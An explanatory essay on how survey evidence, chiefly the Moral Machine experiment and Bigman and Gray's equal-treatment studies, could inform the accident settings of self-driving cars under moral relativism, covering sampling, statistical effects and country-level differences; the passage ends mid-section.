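# What evidence could tell engineers how a society wants self-driving cars to behave in accidents

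## What a car that follows local moral belief would need to know

A self-driving car will sometimes be in an accident where somebody gets hurt whatever the car does. Its accident algorithm is the part of its programming that determines who bears the harm or risk, and philosophers have argued since the mid-2010s over what that algorithm should contain. *The Relativistic Car* (Pölzler 2021) uses an example from the Moral Machine, a worldwide online survey, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills a boy crossing the street against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it kills an adult crossing on a "go ahead" signal.

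Traffic law settles most of what a car does, but Pölzler thinks it leaves some choices in accidents open. When he wrote, driverless cars had been carrying passengers in Phoenix for more than a year, and no law there covered the choice between the boy and the adult. Legislators can't foresee every situation on the road, so some of the car's decisions will depend on moral judgement, and the law doesn't settle whose judgement that should be.

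Moral universalism is the view that one true morality applies to everybody, whatever they believe. If sparing the boy is right, it is right in both Austria and Japan, and a society that believes otherwise is mistaken. Moral relativism is the view that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the beliefs, traditions, practices or feelings of individuals or groups. In the simple version that Pölzler uses, an action is right in a society if and only if most of its members believe it is right. A universalist who wants the car to spare the boy needs an argument that holds in every society, such as a utilitarian comparison of the total good and harm each option produces. A relativist of Pölzler's kind needs evidence that most members of the society believe sparing him is right.

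Nearly everyone who wrote about accident algorithms before him assumed universalism. His case for relativism is that cultures disagree widely about morals, and he finds it easier to believe that each has its own moral truth than that whole cultures are wrong. He also cites surveys in which many ordinary people thought both sides of a moral disagreement could be right. He acknowledges some gaps in this case. Two cultures may share their morals and differ only over facts, or one of them may be biased about its own practices. He concludes that nobody knows whether universalism or relativism is true, and he does not endorse the car he goes on to describe.

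The relativistic car changes its settings from one territory to the next. In the worldwide survey, respondents from a group of countries that includes China gave less weight to sparing the young than respondents from a group that includes Russia. A weight is a number that sets how much one consideration counts in a decision. A relativistic car driving from Russia into China would therefore lower the weight on the boy's youth at the border. Whether this would change whom it kills depends on how much the crossing signal counts in each country.

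Driverless taxis already operate in many jurisdictions. Alphabet's Waymo was open to the public in 14 US cities on 2 September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and added Las Vegas two weeks later (Popa 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*). It plans to open in Munich in 2027 (Holt 2026, *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027*). Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese company Baidu, was running or testing cars in 30 cities by October and had a driverless commercial service in Dubai (杨 2026, *百度Q3财报*).

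The relativistic car follows only the moral beliefs of the society it is driving in, whose members' lives depend on its settings. It ignores the beliefs of the manufacturer's society, and it has no dial for the owner's personal ethics. Local driving habits count only where they match local beliefs. Suppose most drivers in a city would swerve by reflex to save a child, but believe on reflection that it is wrong to swerve into someone who is crossing lawfully. If the car could save a child there only by hitting a lawful pedestrian, it would stay on course and kill the child. Recordings of how people drive are therefore at best indirect evidence of how such a car should behave.

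### Two kinds of data

Pölzler names two kinds of data that could reveal local moral beliefs. Researchers could ask people directly how a self-driving car should behave in an accident. Or they could find out which general moral principles and values people hold, such as care, fairness, loyalty or respect for authority, and infer what they would believe about cars.

He calls the direct data "presumably more relevant" but does not argue for this. The closest he comes to giving a reason is a remark elsewhere in the paper that anyone who relies on general values must explain how to derive a verdict on a particular case from them. The case of the boy and the adult shows how hard that is. If a society prizes both care for the vulnerable and respect for rules, the first value favours the boy and the second favours the adult. An engineer who knows that both values are strong still doesn't know which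 one takes priority, and the obvious way to find out is to ask people about crashes. Fairness is no easier to apply, since it could mean putting the risk on the person who ignored the signal or giving both people the same chance.

Surveys can't cover every crash. A real crash will differ from the ones in a questionnaire in speed, distance or the number of people in the road, so engineers need some principle about which differences matter before they can apply the survey's results to it. The presumption in favor of direct data therefore looks sound for cases that researchers have put to people, but engineers need some kind of inference for the rest.

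### Four words that change the answer

Even if researchers ask directly, they still have to decide what to count, because Pölzler deliberately leaves four terms in his definition of relativism open: society, majority, moral and belief. How researchers define these terms can change the result. In an invented country of ten million adults, six million live in the north, where 70% believe the car should spare the boy, and four million live in the south, where 35% do. Everyone else believes it should spare the adult.

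**Society.** If the country is treated as one society, every car in it should spare the boy, because 5.6 million people, or 56%, favor that. If the north and south are treated as separate societies, only northern cars should spare the boy, and southern cars should spare the adult. A "culture" could also be as large as a cluster of countries spanning continents or as small as Bavaria. Pölzler estimates that a car could manage with two settings for how much youth counts if it used the survey's clusters, but might need hundreds or even thousands if it used small units. Each unit also needs its own sample. If a poll of 1,000 people is enough for one society, polling a thousand societies takes a million respondents each time the survey is run.

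**Majority.** If a simple majority is enough, the view held by 56% is the dominant belief nationwide. Under a two-thirds rule, neither the country as a whole nor the south, where 65% would spare the adult, has a dominant belief. Somebody would then have to decide what a car does where no belief dominates, which the survey doesn't address. The threshold also affects how many people need to be surveyed. A random sample of about 270 is enough to distinguish 56% from one half at the usual 95% confidence, while distinguishing the south's 65% from two thirds takes about 3,200. Whatever the threshold, people may hold values that are hard to compare, such as safety and efficiency in arguments about speed limits, and their verdicts on different crashes may then not form a consistent rule.

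For a relativist, only moral beliefs count, so engineers need to separate them from mere preferences. Suppose that of every 100 people in the country, 56 say the car should spare a boy and 44 say it should spare an adult. If 16 of the 56 have children and are only saying what they would like, without thinking the other choice wrong, their answers don't count. That leaves 40 people for the boy and, if the other side's answers are all moral beliefs, 44 for the adult, so the car should spare the adult. To detect this, researchers need to ask people for more than a choice between outcomes. It is unclear what else they should ask, because philosophers dispute what makes a belief moral. Proposed criteria include that it makes a categorical demand, that it motivates whoever holds it, and that it concerns harm and benefit.

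**Belief** can mean a gut reaction or the result of careful reflection. If ten of the original 56 change sides after an hour's discussion, the majority shifts to favor the adult, 54 to 46. Researchers can measure gut reactions by hurrying people, or considered beliefs by giving them information, counterarguments and time. There is no reason to expect the two methods to produce the same numbers.

Researchers who report which outcome most people in a country chose in a survey are assuming definitions of all four terms, even if they don't mean to. Pölzler expects any set of definitions to be philosophically controversial, so people can reasonably dispute what any such study measured, and surveying more respondents will not settle the dispute.

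### What the data would have to be like

Pölzler gives three examples of practical requirements that a survey must still meet once the definitions are settled. The first is a representative sample, meaning one whose make-up matches that of the population. People who find a survey online and choose to take it may differ from their neighbours in ways that affect their answers, and recruiting more such volunteers does not fix this.

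He also says researchers should repeat the survey at short intervals because beliefs change, which he thinks is especially likely when self-driving cars are first introduced. He doesn't say how short, so an engineer can't tell from the paper whether a two-year-old survey is still usable.

The last requirement is ecological validity, the degree to which results carry over to real life. A survey that contains only life-and-death choices may not meet it, because people may have no clear intuitions about such extreme cases and may find them unrealistic or even funny. Such a survey also leaves out ordinary driving, in which a car mostly shifts small risks from one road user to another.

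Reliability and validity, two terms from measurement theory, help in judging any of this evidence. A measurement is reliable to the degree that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the degree that it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that shows three kilos too many every morning is reliable but not valid. A survey of volunteers can have the same fault. A second million volunteers might reproduce the first million's figure almost exactly, and that figure might still be wrong for the country.

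Unreliable answers can also distort the result. In the north of the invented country, 70% would spare the boy. If one answer in five is the opposite of what the person believes, because people misread the question or click carelessly, the survey records 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62, or 62%. That is still a simple majority, but under a two-thirds rule the north loses its setting even though nobody there has changed their mind. Such errors also make the demand for repetition harder to meet than it sounds. A fall from 70% to 62% between two surveys could reflect a real shift in belief or careless respondents. To tell which, researchers need to know how often people give the same answer when they are asked again before their beliefs have had time to change.

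Pölzler also worries about dishonesty. A car whose settings follow surveys needs regular updates, and each update gives a government or company a chance to adjust the wording of a question, poll only the part of the population that suits it, drop unwelcome results or invent new ones. Universalist algorithms can be tampered with too, but he thinks tampering would be harder to spot in settings that are constantly changing for legitimate reasons.

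### Why people who reject relativism may want the data

A committed universalist might still fund the survey. Human error causes the overwhelming majority of road accidents, so self-driving cars could prevent a great many deaths, and more if people accept them sooner. Pölzler predicts that people will be more willing to buy such cars, and to support laws in their favour, if the cars do what those people believe is right. A utilitarian could therefore agree to a setting she thinks slightly wrong because faster adoption would save lives. The argument depends on how strongly accident settings affect demand, and he cites no measurement of that. Many people already ride in self-driving cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026. But those passengers chose to ride,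 and pedestrians and voters may be less accepting.

Another reason concerns countries that import the cars, since a manufacturer that wants to respect their moral views has to know what those views are. Pölzler expected the cars to be made mainly in the US, Germany and Japan, and feared "moral colonialism", in which a small part of humanity imposes its moral views on the rest. Baidu's service in Dubai suggests that China belongs on his list too. A universalist can share this fear, because people can believe their own morality is true without thinking they should force it on others.

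Engineers would also face uncertainty about ethical theory. Utilitarians, contractualists (who hold, roughly, that an act is right if it fits principles people could agree to) and deontologists (who hold, roughly, that it is right if it respects duties and rights) give different instructions for the same crash, and philosophers have not settled which of them is correct. Pölzler points out that a relativist avoids most of this uncertainty, because the instruction is always to follow the local majority. This is little help to someone who rejects relativism and thinks the majority could be wrong. But his more modest point still applies if relativism is false. When the moral answer is uncertain, practical considerations such as public acceptance deserve more weight, and those depend on what people believe.

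The political argument for using survey data doesn't depend on any view about moral truth. *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020) treats the programming of these cars as a decision that people make together, so neither a single moral theory nor social science can supply the complete answer. Survey data can then be one input. This fits the conclusion of the book chapter *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* that public moral preferences matter to the ethics of self-driving cars despite the worldwide survey's limits. Hardly anyone wants these preferences to be the only input, because majorities can be prejudiced, and Pölzler finds relativism most plausible with some limits that no majority can override. Some people would do without the surveys. A researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) holds that the existing social contract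 around driving should apply to automated vehicles and essentially solves the problem.

No developer seems to have said publicly that it uses data on moral beliefs to program its cars. Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, reviewed 86 business and technical reports from 29 companies with permits to test in California and found no dilemma of the boy-and-adult kind. The closest was a statement by Nuro, which builds delivery vehicles without passengers, that in an unavoidable collision its vehicle could put people's safety ahead of its cargo. Otherwise the companies relied on traffic rules and collision-avoidance technology. Martinho and colleagues acknowledge that reports written for investors and regulators may leave things out, and these reports are now at least six years old. More recent statements have the same emphasis,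 though. In The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024), a Waymo product director talks about preventing accidents, and the safety framework that the robotaxi company Zoox published in August 2026 covers hazards, tests and measures of risk, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026).

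## The Moral Machine: forty million choices between two crashes

The largest attempt to ask people directly how a self-driving car should behave in an accident was the Moral Machine, a website launched on 23 June 2016 to accompany an article in *Science*. Awad and Dsouza, in *Inside the Moral Machine*, say they modelled it on personality quizzes so that visitors would share it, and that the traffic brought it down within half an hour. By 20 December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million choices there. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, used those choices to give each country a profile of moral preferences, which is close to what a relativistic car needs.

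The Moral Machine researchers wanted this many respondents because an ordinary survey can test only a few considerations at a time, such as whether people would spare many lives rather than few, or the young rather than the old. A dozen such considerations combine into millions of possible crashes, and comparing countries multiplies the number of respondents needed.

### Thirteen dilemmas at a time

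Visitors judged 13 dilemmas per session. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and it will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The site showed the two outcomes as pictures, asked "What should the self-driving car do?" and recorded which one the visitor clicked. Visitors could also open a written description. Each group had one to five members drawn from 20 characters, including a boy, an elderly woman, a homeless person, a male executive, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

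Twelve of the dilemmas tested six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, higher against lower social status, fit against large, and women against men. The thirteenth was completely random. All thirteen also varied in which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing on green, on red or with no signal. These three brought the number of factors in the experiment to nine.

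The often-quoted figure of 26 million scenarios is a count of possible combinations. The six contrasts allow 1,421,927 different pairs of groups. Each pair can appear in 18 settings, because there are two options for which group is in the car's path, three for whether the first group, the second or neither is in the car, and three for the signals. This gives 25,594,686 scenarios. More than four fifths of them compare a larger group with a smaller one, because extra victims can be added in many ways. Only 461 of the pairs test age. Even so, each full session contained two dilemmas for each contrast.

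In every picture, the car recognised all the characters correctly and everyone in its path was certain to die. Awad and colleagues concede that this certainty is technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable.

At the end of a session, visitors saw a summary of their choices next to the average for other users. They could share it, correct it with sliders, and fill in a survey about their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. The analysis of individual differences covers the 492,921 people who completed that survey. The site inferred each visitor's country from their IP address, so a Brazilian student in Lisbon would count towards Portugal.

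### From clicks to effects

A single click doesn't show how much age mattered, because the boy might have been crossing on green while the old man sat in the car. Conjoint analysis estimates the influence of each attribute from many choices between such combinations. This requires mixing the attributes at random. If the younger group is in the car, and in its path, about as often as the older group, the effects of position cancel out over millions of dilemmas, and the difference that remains is due to age. Where the design did not mix attributes evenly, Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers or compared only matching dilemmas.

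The result for each attribute is an average marginal component effect (AMCE), the difference the attribute makes to the probability of being spared, averaged over all the other attributes. For age, it is the share of dilemmas in which respondents spared the younger group minus the share in which they spared the older one. Respondents had to spare exactly one of the two, so if the first share is p, the second is 1 − p, and

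AMCE = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The AMCE for age was 0.49, so p = (1 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.745, which means respondents spared the younger group about 75% of the time. An AMCE of 0 would mean an even split, and an AMCE of 1 would mean they spared the younger group every time. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* lists all nine effects, and the same formula converts each into a share of choices.

| Preference | AMCE | Share of choices (rounded) |
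|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over large people | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

The labels don't fully describe the comparisons behind them. The status figure compares executives with homeless people. "Young over old" combines comparisons of children with adults, adults with the elderly, and children with the elderly, so it doesn't isolate a preference for children.

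The size of an AMCE also depends on which dilemmas go into the average. In the main data, an age dilemma always sets younger people against older ones. The site later added a few dilemmas between groups of the same type, but Awad and colleagues left these out to keep the effects comparable. In their supplement, they expect that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, and raise those of the crossing signal, the passengers and the lane. Age would then fall to about 0.25, below the crossing signal. An engineer therefore can't use the middle column of the table as a set of weights for a car.

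An AMCE also counts choices, while a relativistic car has to follow the majority of people. The 0.06 for staying on course could come from six people in a hundred who never let the car swerve and 94 who ignore the lane. It could also come from a hundred people who each lean slightly towards staying. Even the 0.35 for status doesn't establish that most people favour the executive over the homeless person. Suppose 40 people in a hundred always spare the executive and the other 60 do so 46% of the time. Executives then survive in 67.6% of choices, which gives an AMCE of about 0.35, although most people lean towards the homeless person. If everyone makes the same number of choices, an option has to win more than 75% of them to guarantee that more than half of the people lean towards it. Sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer both exceed 75%, and sparing the young over the old falls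 just short.

Pölzler's example of the boy crossing on red and the adult crossing on green combines three of the nine factors. If their effects add up, each shifts the boy's chances by half its AMCE. He starts at 50%, gains 24.5 points for his youth, loses 17.5 for the red signal and loses 3 because the car has to swerve to save him. Respondents would then spare him 54% of the time. This is a rough guess, and the true share could be above or below half. Respondents may forgive a child for crossing on red more readily than they would an adult, which would raise the share. But the age gap between a boy and an adult is smaller than the gap between a boy and an old man, which would lower it.

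For the world as a whole, researchers could check how people answered a specific dilemma instead of guessing. If the site chose group sizes and pairs with equal probability, one in 30 age dilemmas set a single boy against a single man, which makes roughly 200,000 such choices. A country with 101 respondents who each finished one session would have about seven, spread over 18 settings. With so few choices, engineers have to rely on averages and on some assumption about how those averages combine.

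### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They converted each effect into a z-score, the number of standard deviations a country lies above or below the average across countries. A clustering algorithm then built a tree from these scores. It started with 130 separate countries and merged groups step by step, each time making the merger that added least to the variation within groups. The tree had three large branches near the top.

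The Western branch contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern branch contains Japan, China and Taiwan, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern branch consists of Latin American countries, France, and places with some French influence. These labels are loose, and when the researchers cut the same tree into nine groups instead of three, Hungary and Slovakia ended up with France, Morocco and Mongolia.

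Respondents in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young than those in the other clusters, and respondents in the Southern cluster had a stronger one. Southern respondents also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The preferences for sparing lawful pedestrians and for sparing pedestrians over passengers were about equally strong in all three clusters.

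These are differences in strength. A country with a z-score below zero has a weaker preference than average, but that preference may still be large. In the supplement's plots of all 130 countries, the effects for youth and for saving more lives both run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and the effect for sparing lawful pedestrians runs from about 0.25 to 0.45. Every country appears to lie above zero on these three effects and on those for species, status and fitness, so none appears to reverse these preferences. Each of the other three effects falls to about zero in at least one country. One of them is gender, and Awad and colleagues write that respondents favoured women in "nearly all" countries.

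Rankings and rescaled scores make the differences between countries look larger than they are. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* reports that France ranked 2nd for sparing women and neighbouring Germany 74th. Yet that effect ranges only from about 0 to 0.3 across all countries, which means that respondents spared women between about 50% and 65% of the time. The project's public results page rescales each effect so that the weakest country gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses scores from that page to test robots run by language models, and lists Japan at 0.00 for sparing the many and the United States at 0.68. Even the weakest country in the 2018 plots has an effect of roughly 0.4, which means that its respondents spared the larger group about 70% of the time, so Japan's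 score of 0.00 doesn't show that the Japanese are indifferent to how many people die.

So if two groups differ only in age, a car that follows the more common choice would spare the younger one in all 130 countries. Its choice can differ between countries only when preferences conflict. Suppose youth and obeying the signal both have an effect of 0.40 in some country, which is inside the plotted range for each. The same addition gives the boy a 50 + 20 − 20 − 3 = 47% chance of being spared, so the car would now spare the adult. The outcome changes because two preferences differ in strength, even though neither has reversed. To program such a car, engineers need to know each country's effects to within a few hundredths.

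### Individualism, law and inequality

Awad and colleagues also compared the country profiles with what social scientists already knew about them. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Respondents in countries that score as more individualistic on a standard index had a stronger preference for saving the larger group (correlation 0.50, over 87 countries) and the young (0.43). The researchers attribute the weaker preference for the young in collectivist cultures to those cultures' respect for older people. Respondents were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally in countries where people have more confidence in laws and courts (0.30, over 122 countries). They favoured executives over homeless people more strongly in countries where incomes are more unequal (0.41,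 over 98 countries).

In the broadest cultural comparison, Awad and colleagues measured how far each country's nine effects lie from those of the United States, and compared this with a measure of cultural distance based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of attitudes. The correlation across 72 countries was 0.49, which is substantial for data from an online game. But the square of 0.49 is about 0.24, so cultural distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the countries' ranking. A manufacturer couldn't work out the accident settings for a country from its general culture.

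The researchers note that the correlation with inequality may partly reflect who had the time and the internet connection to play. High-status people may be overrepresented among the respondents, especially in countries where incomes are very unequal. If they favour people like themselves, poorer people in those countries may not share the preference for sparing high-status people. The researchers warn that cars built on such answers could protect their wealthy owners at the expense of others.

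### Who answered, and how many

People found the Moral Machine on their own rather than being sampled. Awad and Dsouza recount that it reached the front page of Reddit twice in October 2016, that popular YouTubers filmed themselves playing it, and that it spread on Japanese Twitter and the Russian network VK. Only 27% of those who later filled in the survey were women, and most respondents had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. About four in five users never completed the survey, so their age, income and education are unknown.

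The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, and chance makes the estimates from the smallest samples imprecise. If 101 people each finish one session, they make 202 choices about age. With p = 0.745, the standard error of p is √(0.745 × 0.255 / 202), or about 0.031, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.06. Because the AMCE is 2p − 1, its margin is twice as wide, ±0.12, so the 95% interval for the effect of youth in that country runs from 0.37 to 0.61. That interval is at least as wide as the spread between the countries in the plots, so the survey can't show whether people in such a country favor the young unusually strongly or unusually weakly. If everyone's second answer repeated their first, the margin would grow to ±0.17. The sample is still large enough to show that most choices favor the younger group, since an effect of 0.37 means sparing that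 group 68% of the time.

For the country with 448,125 respondents, the same calculation gives a margin of about ±0.002, so the remaining worry is self-selection. Suppose the sort of people who play the game make up a tenth of a country and spare the young 75% of the time, while everyone else does so 60% of the time. The true share is then 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 60 = 61.5%, an AMCE of 0.23, but the website's data would give 0.50.

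The worldwide figures are also skewed toward the countries that sent the most visitors, such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. Awad and colleagues considered weighting every country equally, or by population, and found each option open to criticism. The choice of weighting hardly matters to a relativist, because the 0.49 in the table isn't the belief of any particular society.

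It is also unclear whether the clicks express moral beliefs or only preferences. The site asked what the car "should" do, but the paper describes visitors as choosing the outcome they find preferable, and the supplement describes it as the one they find most acceptable. Respondents spared a lone criminal less often than a lone dog, and it is hard to tell how many would defend that in front of a legislature. Few visitors seem to have arrived with settled views. Awad and Dsouza noticed that YouTubers would make up a rule after a few scenarios, and then the next scenario would upset it.

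### The authors' defence

Awad and colleagues don't claim that their respondents are representative, but they use several kinds of evidence to argue that the data are still informative.

The researchers also reweighted the American answers to match the census, a method called post-stratification. They divided American survey-takers into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and compared each cell's share of the sample with its share of the population. If older women on low incomes made up three times as large a share of the census as of the Moral Machine sample, each such respondent counted three times. Twenty cells, with less than 4% of the population, had no respondents and were left out. Reweighting barely changed the effects, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers.

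This result fits the researchers' finding that age, gender, education, income, politics and religion each had little influence on people's choices. No group they examined reversed any of the nine preferences. If men and women answer almost alike, a surplus of men has little effect on the results. But reweighting can correct only for traits that somebody measured. It assumes that pensioners who play a viral game about car crashes represent those who would never open it, and the two groups may differ in ways that a census doesn't record. The researchers themselves call this a strong assumption, and they tested only one country out of 130.

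The researchers also point out that the clusters resemble known cultural maps. They compared the nine-group version of their tree with the nine cultural regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists derive from surveys of values. About 59% of the countries fell in a group where their own cultural region was the largest, a far higher share than in 1,000 random groupings. The three main clusters also remained when the researchers used only answers from people who hadn't opened the written description, so differences in language don't explain them.

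Random noise would not produce such a pattern, so the differences between countries contain real information. The pattern is much weaker evidence for the size of the effects themselves. If self-selection had inflated the effect of youth by 0.1 in every country, the z-scores, clusters and correlations would all stay the same, but every car programmed from the data would give youth too much weight. If self-selection works differently in different countries, as the researchers suspect for status and inequality, it can also create some of the differences that look cultural.

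Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions*, put a similar but simpler question to better samples, quasi-representative groups of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. When respondents could not choose equal treatment, 96.1% would program cars to save children rather than elderly people, and 99.6% would save more lives rather than fewer. These preferences run in the same direction as the Moral Machine's, but the preference for the young is much stronger. The 96.1% corresponds to an AMCE of 0.92, nearly twice the Moral Machine's 0.49. Part of the gap probably arises because Bigman and Gray asked for a general policy on children and the elderly, while the Moral Machine mixed in adults, signals and lanes that could outweigh age. Engineers would get very different estimates of the preference for youth depending on the question format.

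Running such a check in every country would be expensive. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, used the same website to study classic trolley problems and estimated that a third of their participants were young, college-educated men. They knew of no research group that had tried to survey moral preferences in nationally representative samples from that many countries.

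The 2018 paper also argues that its respondents arguably resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who will be the first to use driverless cars. This is a poor reason for a relativist to accept the sample, though it may be useful to a company's marketing department. The society whose beliefs count includes pedestrians, who are exposed to the cars whether or not they ever ride in one.

### Warnings and later uses

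Awad and colleagues write that policymakers "should not embrace our data as the final word" on what societies prefer, and that public opinion need not decide policy. They mention that Germany's official rules forbid distinctions by age, and they ask only that a government that gives children no priority be ready to explain why. In the accepted manuscript of the paper, they add that the preferences for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course seem too weak to matter much for policy, and that they hope governments will hold their own public consultations. Awad and Dsouza say they told journalists that they weren't recommending the data for training real cars.

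Researchers still use the data heavily, mostly to test methods. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits one set of moral weights to each country and treats the country as a single voter. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) works with individuals, screens out bots and keeps only people who gave between 100 and 500 responses. Screening out bots is a useful addition, because Awad and colleagues don't list them among the exclusions for their main analysis. Filtering by number of responses gives more information about each person but makes the sample even less typical, since the average user made about 17 choices and 100 choices amount to more than seven full sessions.

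The answers are also getting old, since people gave them in 2016 and 2017. Awad and colleagues describe them in the manuscript as a baseline from before the cars were on the road, and expected that preferences might change once the cars had killed people whose names the public knew. Reanalysing the same answers can't show whether preferences have changed since then.

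## Adding a third answer: treat the victims equally

A Moral Machine user who thought a car should ignore people's ages had no way to say so, because every answer saved one group and killed the other. Bigman and Gray, two psychologists, suspected that this forced choice had produced some of the preferences in the results. Asking whether a car should kill men or women assumes that it will treat them differently. They give the example of a survey that made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want racist cars.

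To test this, they randomly gave 2,352 Americans and Britons one of two versions of a survey. Both versions had eight questions about general policy, one for each of the Moral Machine's factors except humans against pets. In one version, the question about age let respondents program cars to kill children and save the elderly, or to kill the elderly and save children. The other version added a third answer to each question, to treat the lives of both groups equally.

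When people could also choose to treat the victims equally, support for saving the children fell from 96.1% to 22.2%, while 77.3% chose equal treatment and 0.5% chose to save the elderly. On gender, 87.7% chose to save women when they had only two answers, but 97.9% chose equal treatment once it was offered. Support for saving more lives fell from 99.6% to 60.0%, with 39.7% choosing equal treatment and 0.3% choosing to save fewer.

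People leaned the same way in both versions. When they had three answers, about 98% of those who still took sides on age favoured children. A two-answer survey can therefore show which group people would rather save, but not how many of them think a car should act on that preference. Engineers could build a car that ignores age or can't detect it, so the third answer is more than a way to dodge the question.

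Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people, more than a fifth of their respondents, for failing attention checks. One check asked whether equal treatment had been among the answers. People who had picked it were probably more likely to remember it, so the check may have inflated the share choosing equal treatment. But this can't explain the result on age. If exclusions were equally common in both versions, and every excluded person would have saved the children, about 61% would still have chosen equal treatment.

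### Putting the killing back in

The third answer was also the only one that didn't mention killing, so some people may have read it as a way to save everyone. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car would "decide who to kill and who to save without considering" whether someone was, for example, a man or a woman. When the choice was about age, 61.1% chose this answer and 38.8% chose to save the young. When it was about numbers, 17.9% chose this answer and 81.6% chose to save more lives.

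Later accounts disagree about which question was the exception to the preference for equality. The Moral Machine researchers name the number of lives, while *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* names obeying the law. Both are partly right. In the first study, equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about the number of lives. In the second study, that question was again an exception, but so was the one about the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed it. A misprint in the second study's supplementary table adds to the confusion by swapping the figures for saving more and fewer lives, as Bigman confirmed to the chapter's authors.

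In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes. But neither car matched the view of a respondent who wanted to favor children but not executives, so the result is weak evidence about age alone.

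### The Moral Machine's sliders

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the wording of the third answer made it attractive. Bigman and Gray could just as well have written, they say, that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", though this could mean killing both. Between the first study and the second, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, which Awad and colleagues attribute to the new wording. A change in respondents may also explain some of the fall. The first study used quasi-representative samples from two countries, and the second used Americans from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, with an average age of 35.

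Another argument in the reply is that Moral Machine users could have ignored age if they had wanted to. Every dilemma varied at least two factors, so a user could always decide by something else, such as the car's lane. If millions had done that, the effect of age would have been close to zero instead of 0.49. This is true, but it would have been hard for people taking an online quiz, who would have had to invent a rule nobody had suggested and stick to it for 13 dilemmas.

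Their best evidence comes from a page of the website that they had left out of the 2018 paper. After the 13 dilemmas, users could open this page and adjust one slider for each of the nine factors. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and users who wanted the car to ignore age could set it to the middle. At least one slider was moved by 585,531 people. Their final settings still clearly favoured humans over pets, larger groups, the young and lawful pedestrians. The most common setting was the middle for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving versus staying on course, which fits the small effects of those factors in the dilemmas.

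Users' slider settings contradicted their clicks only on social status. Users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas, but their most common slider setting was equal treatment. Awad and colleagues think these users would probably be unhappy with a car that acted on the bias in their clicks. A relativist who cares about considered beliefs and not gut reactions therefore has a reason to trust the sliders over the clicks.

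However, the site started each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices they had just made, rather than in the middle. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* suggests that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. Awad and colleagues also analysed each slider using only the people who had moved it, and found the same pattern. That excludes users who couldn't be bothered to move it, but someone who dragged a slider halfway to the middle may still have been influenced by where it started. For at least one factor, only 190,862 people, about a third, moved the slider.

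The status result shows that many users would contradict their own clicks, so a wish to be consistent can't be the whole explanation. The two teams' findings also agree more than their exchange suggests. When every answer option in Bigman and Gray's survey mentioned killing, large majorities wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), and majorities wanted them to consider numbers and the law. The most common slider settings matched these preferences on all five factors. The findings differ mainly on age, where most slider users favoured the young and most of Bigman and Gray's respondents didn't.

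### Why "equally" isn't an instruction

Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, think that people want the car to be impartial in such cases. They take the idea from the philosopher Bernard Gert, for whom a choice is impartial if a certain sort of consideration doesn't influence it, in this case the victims' personal characteristics. Impartiality rules out sparing the woman because she is a woman, but the car also needs a decision rule to determine who dies.

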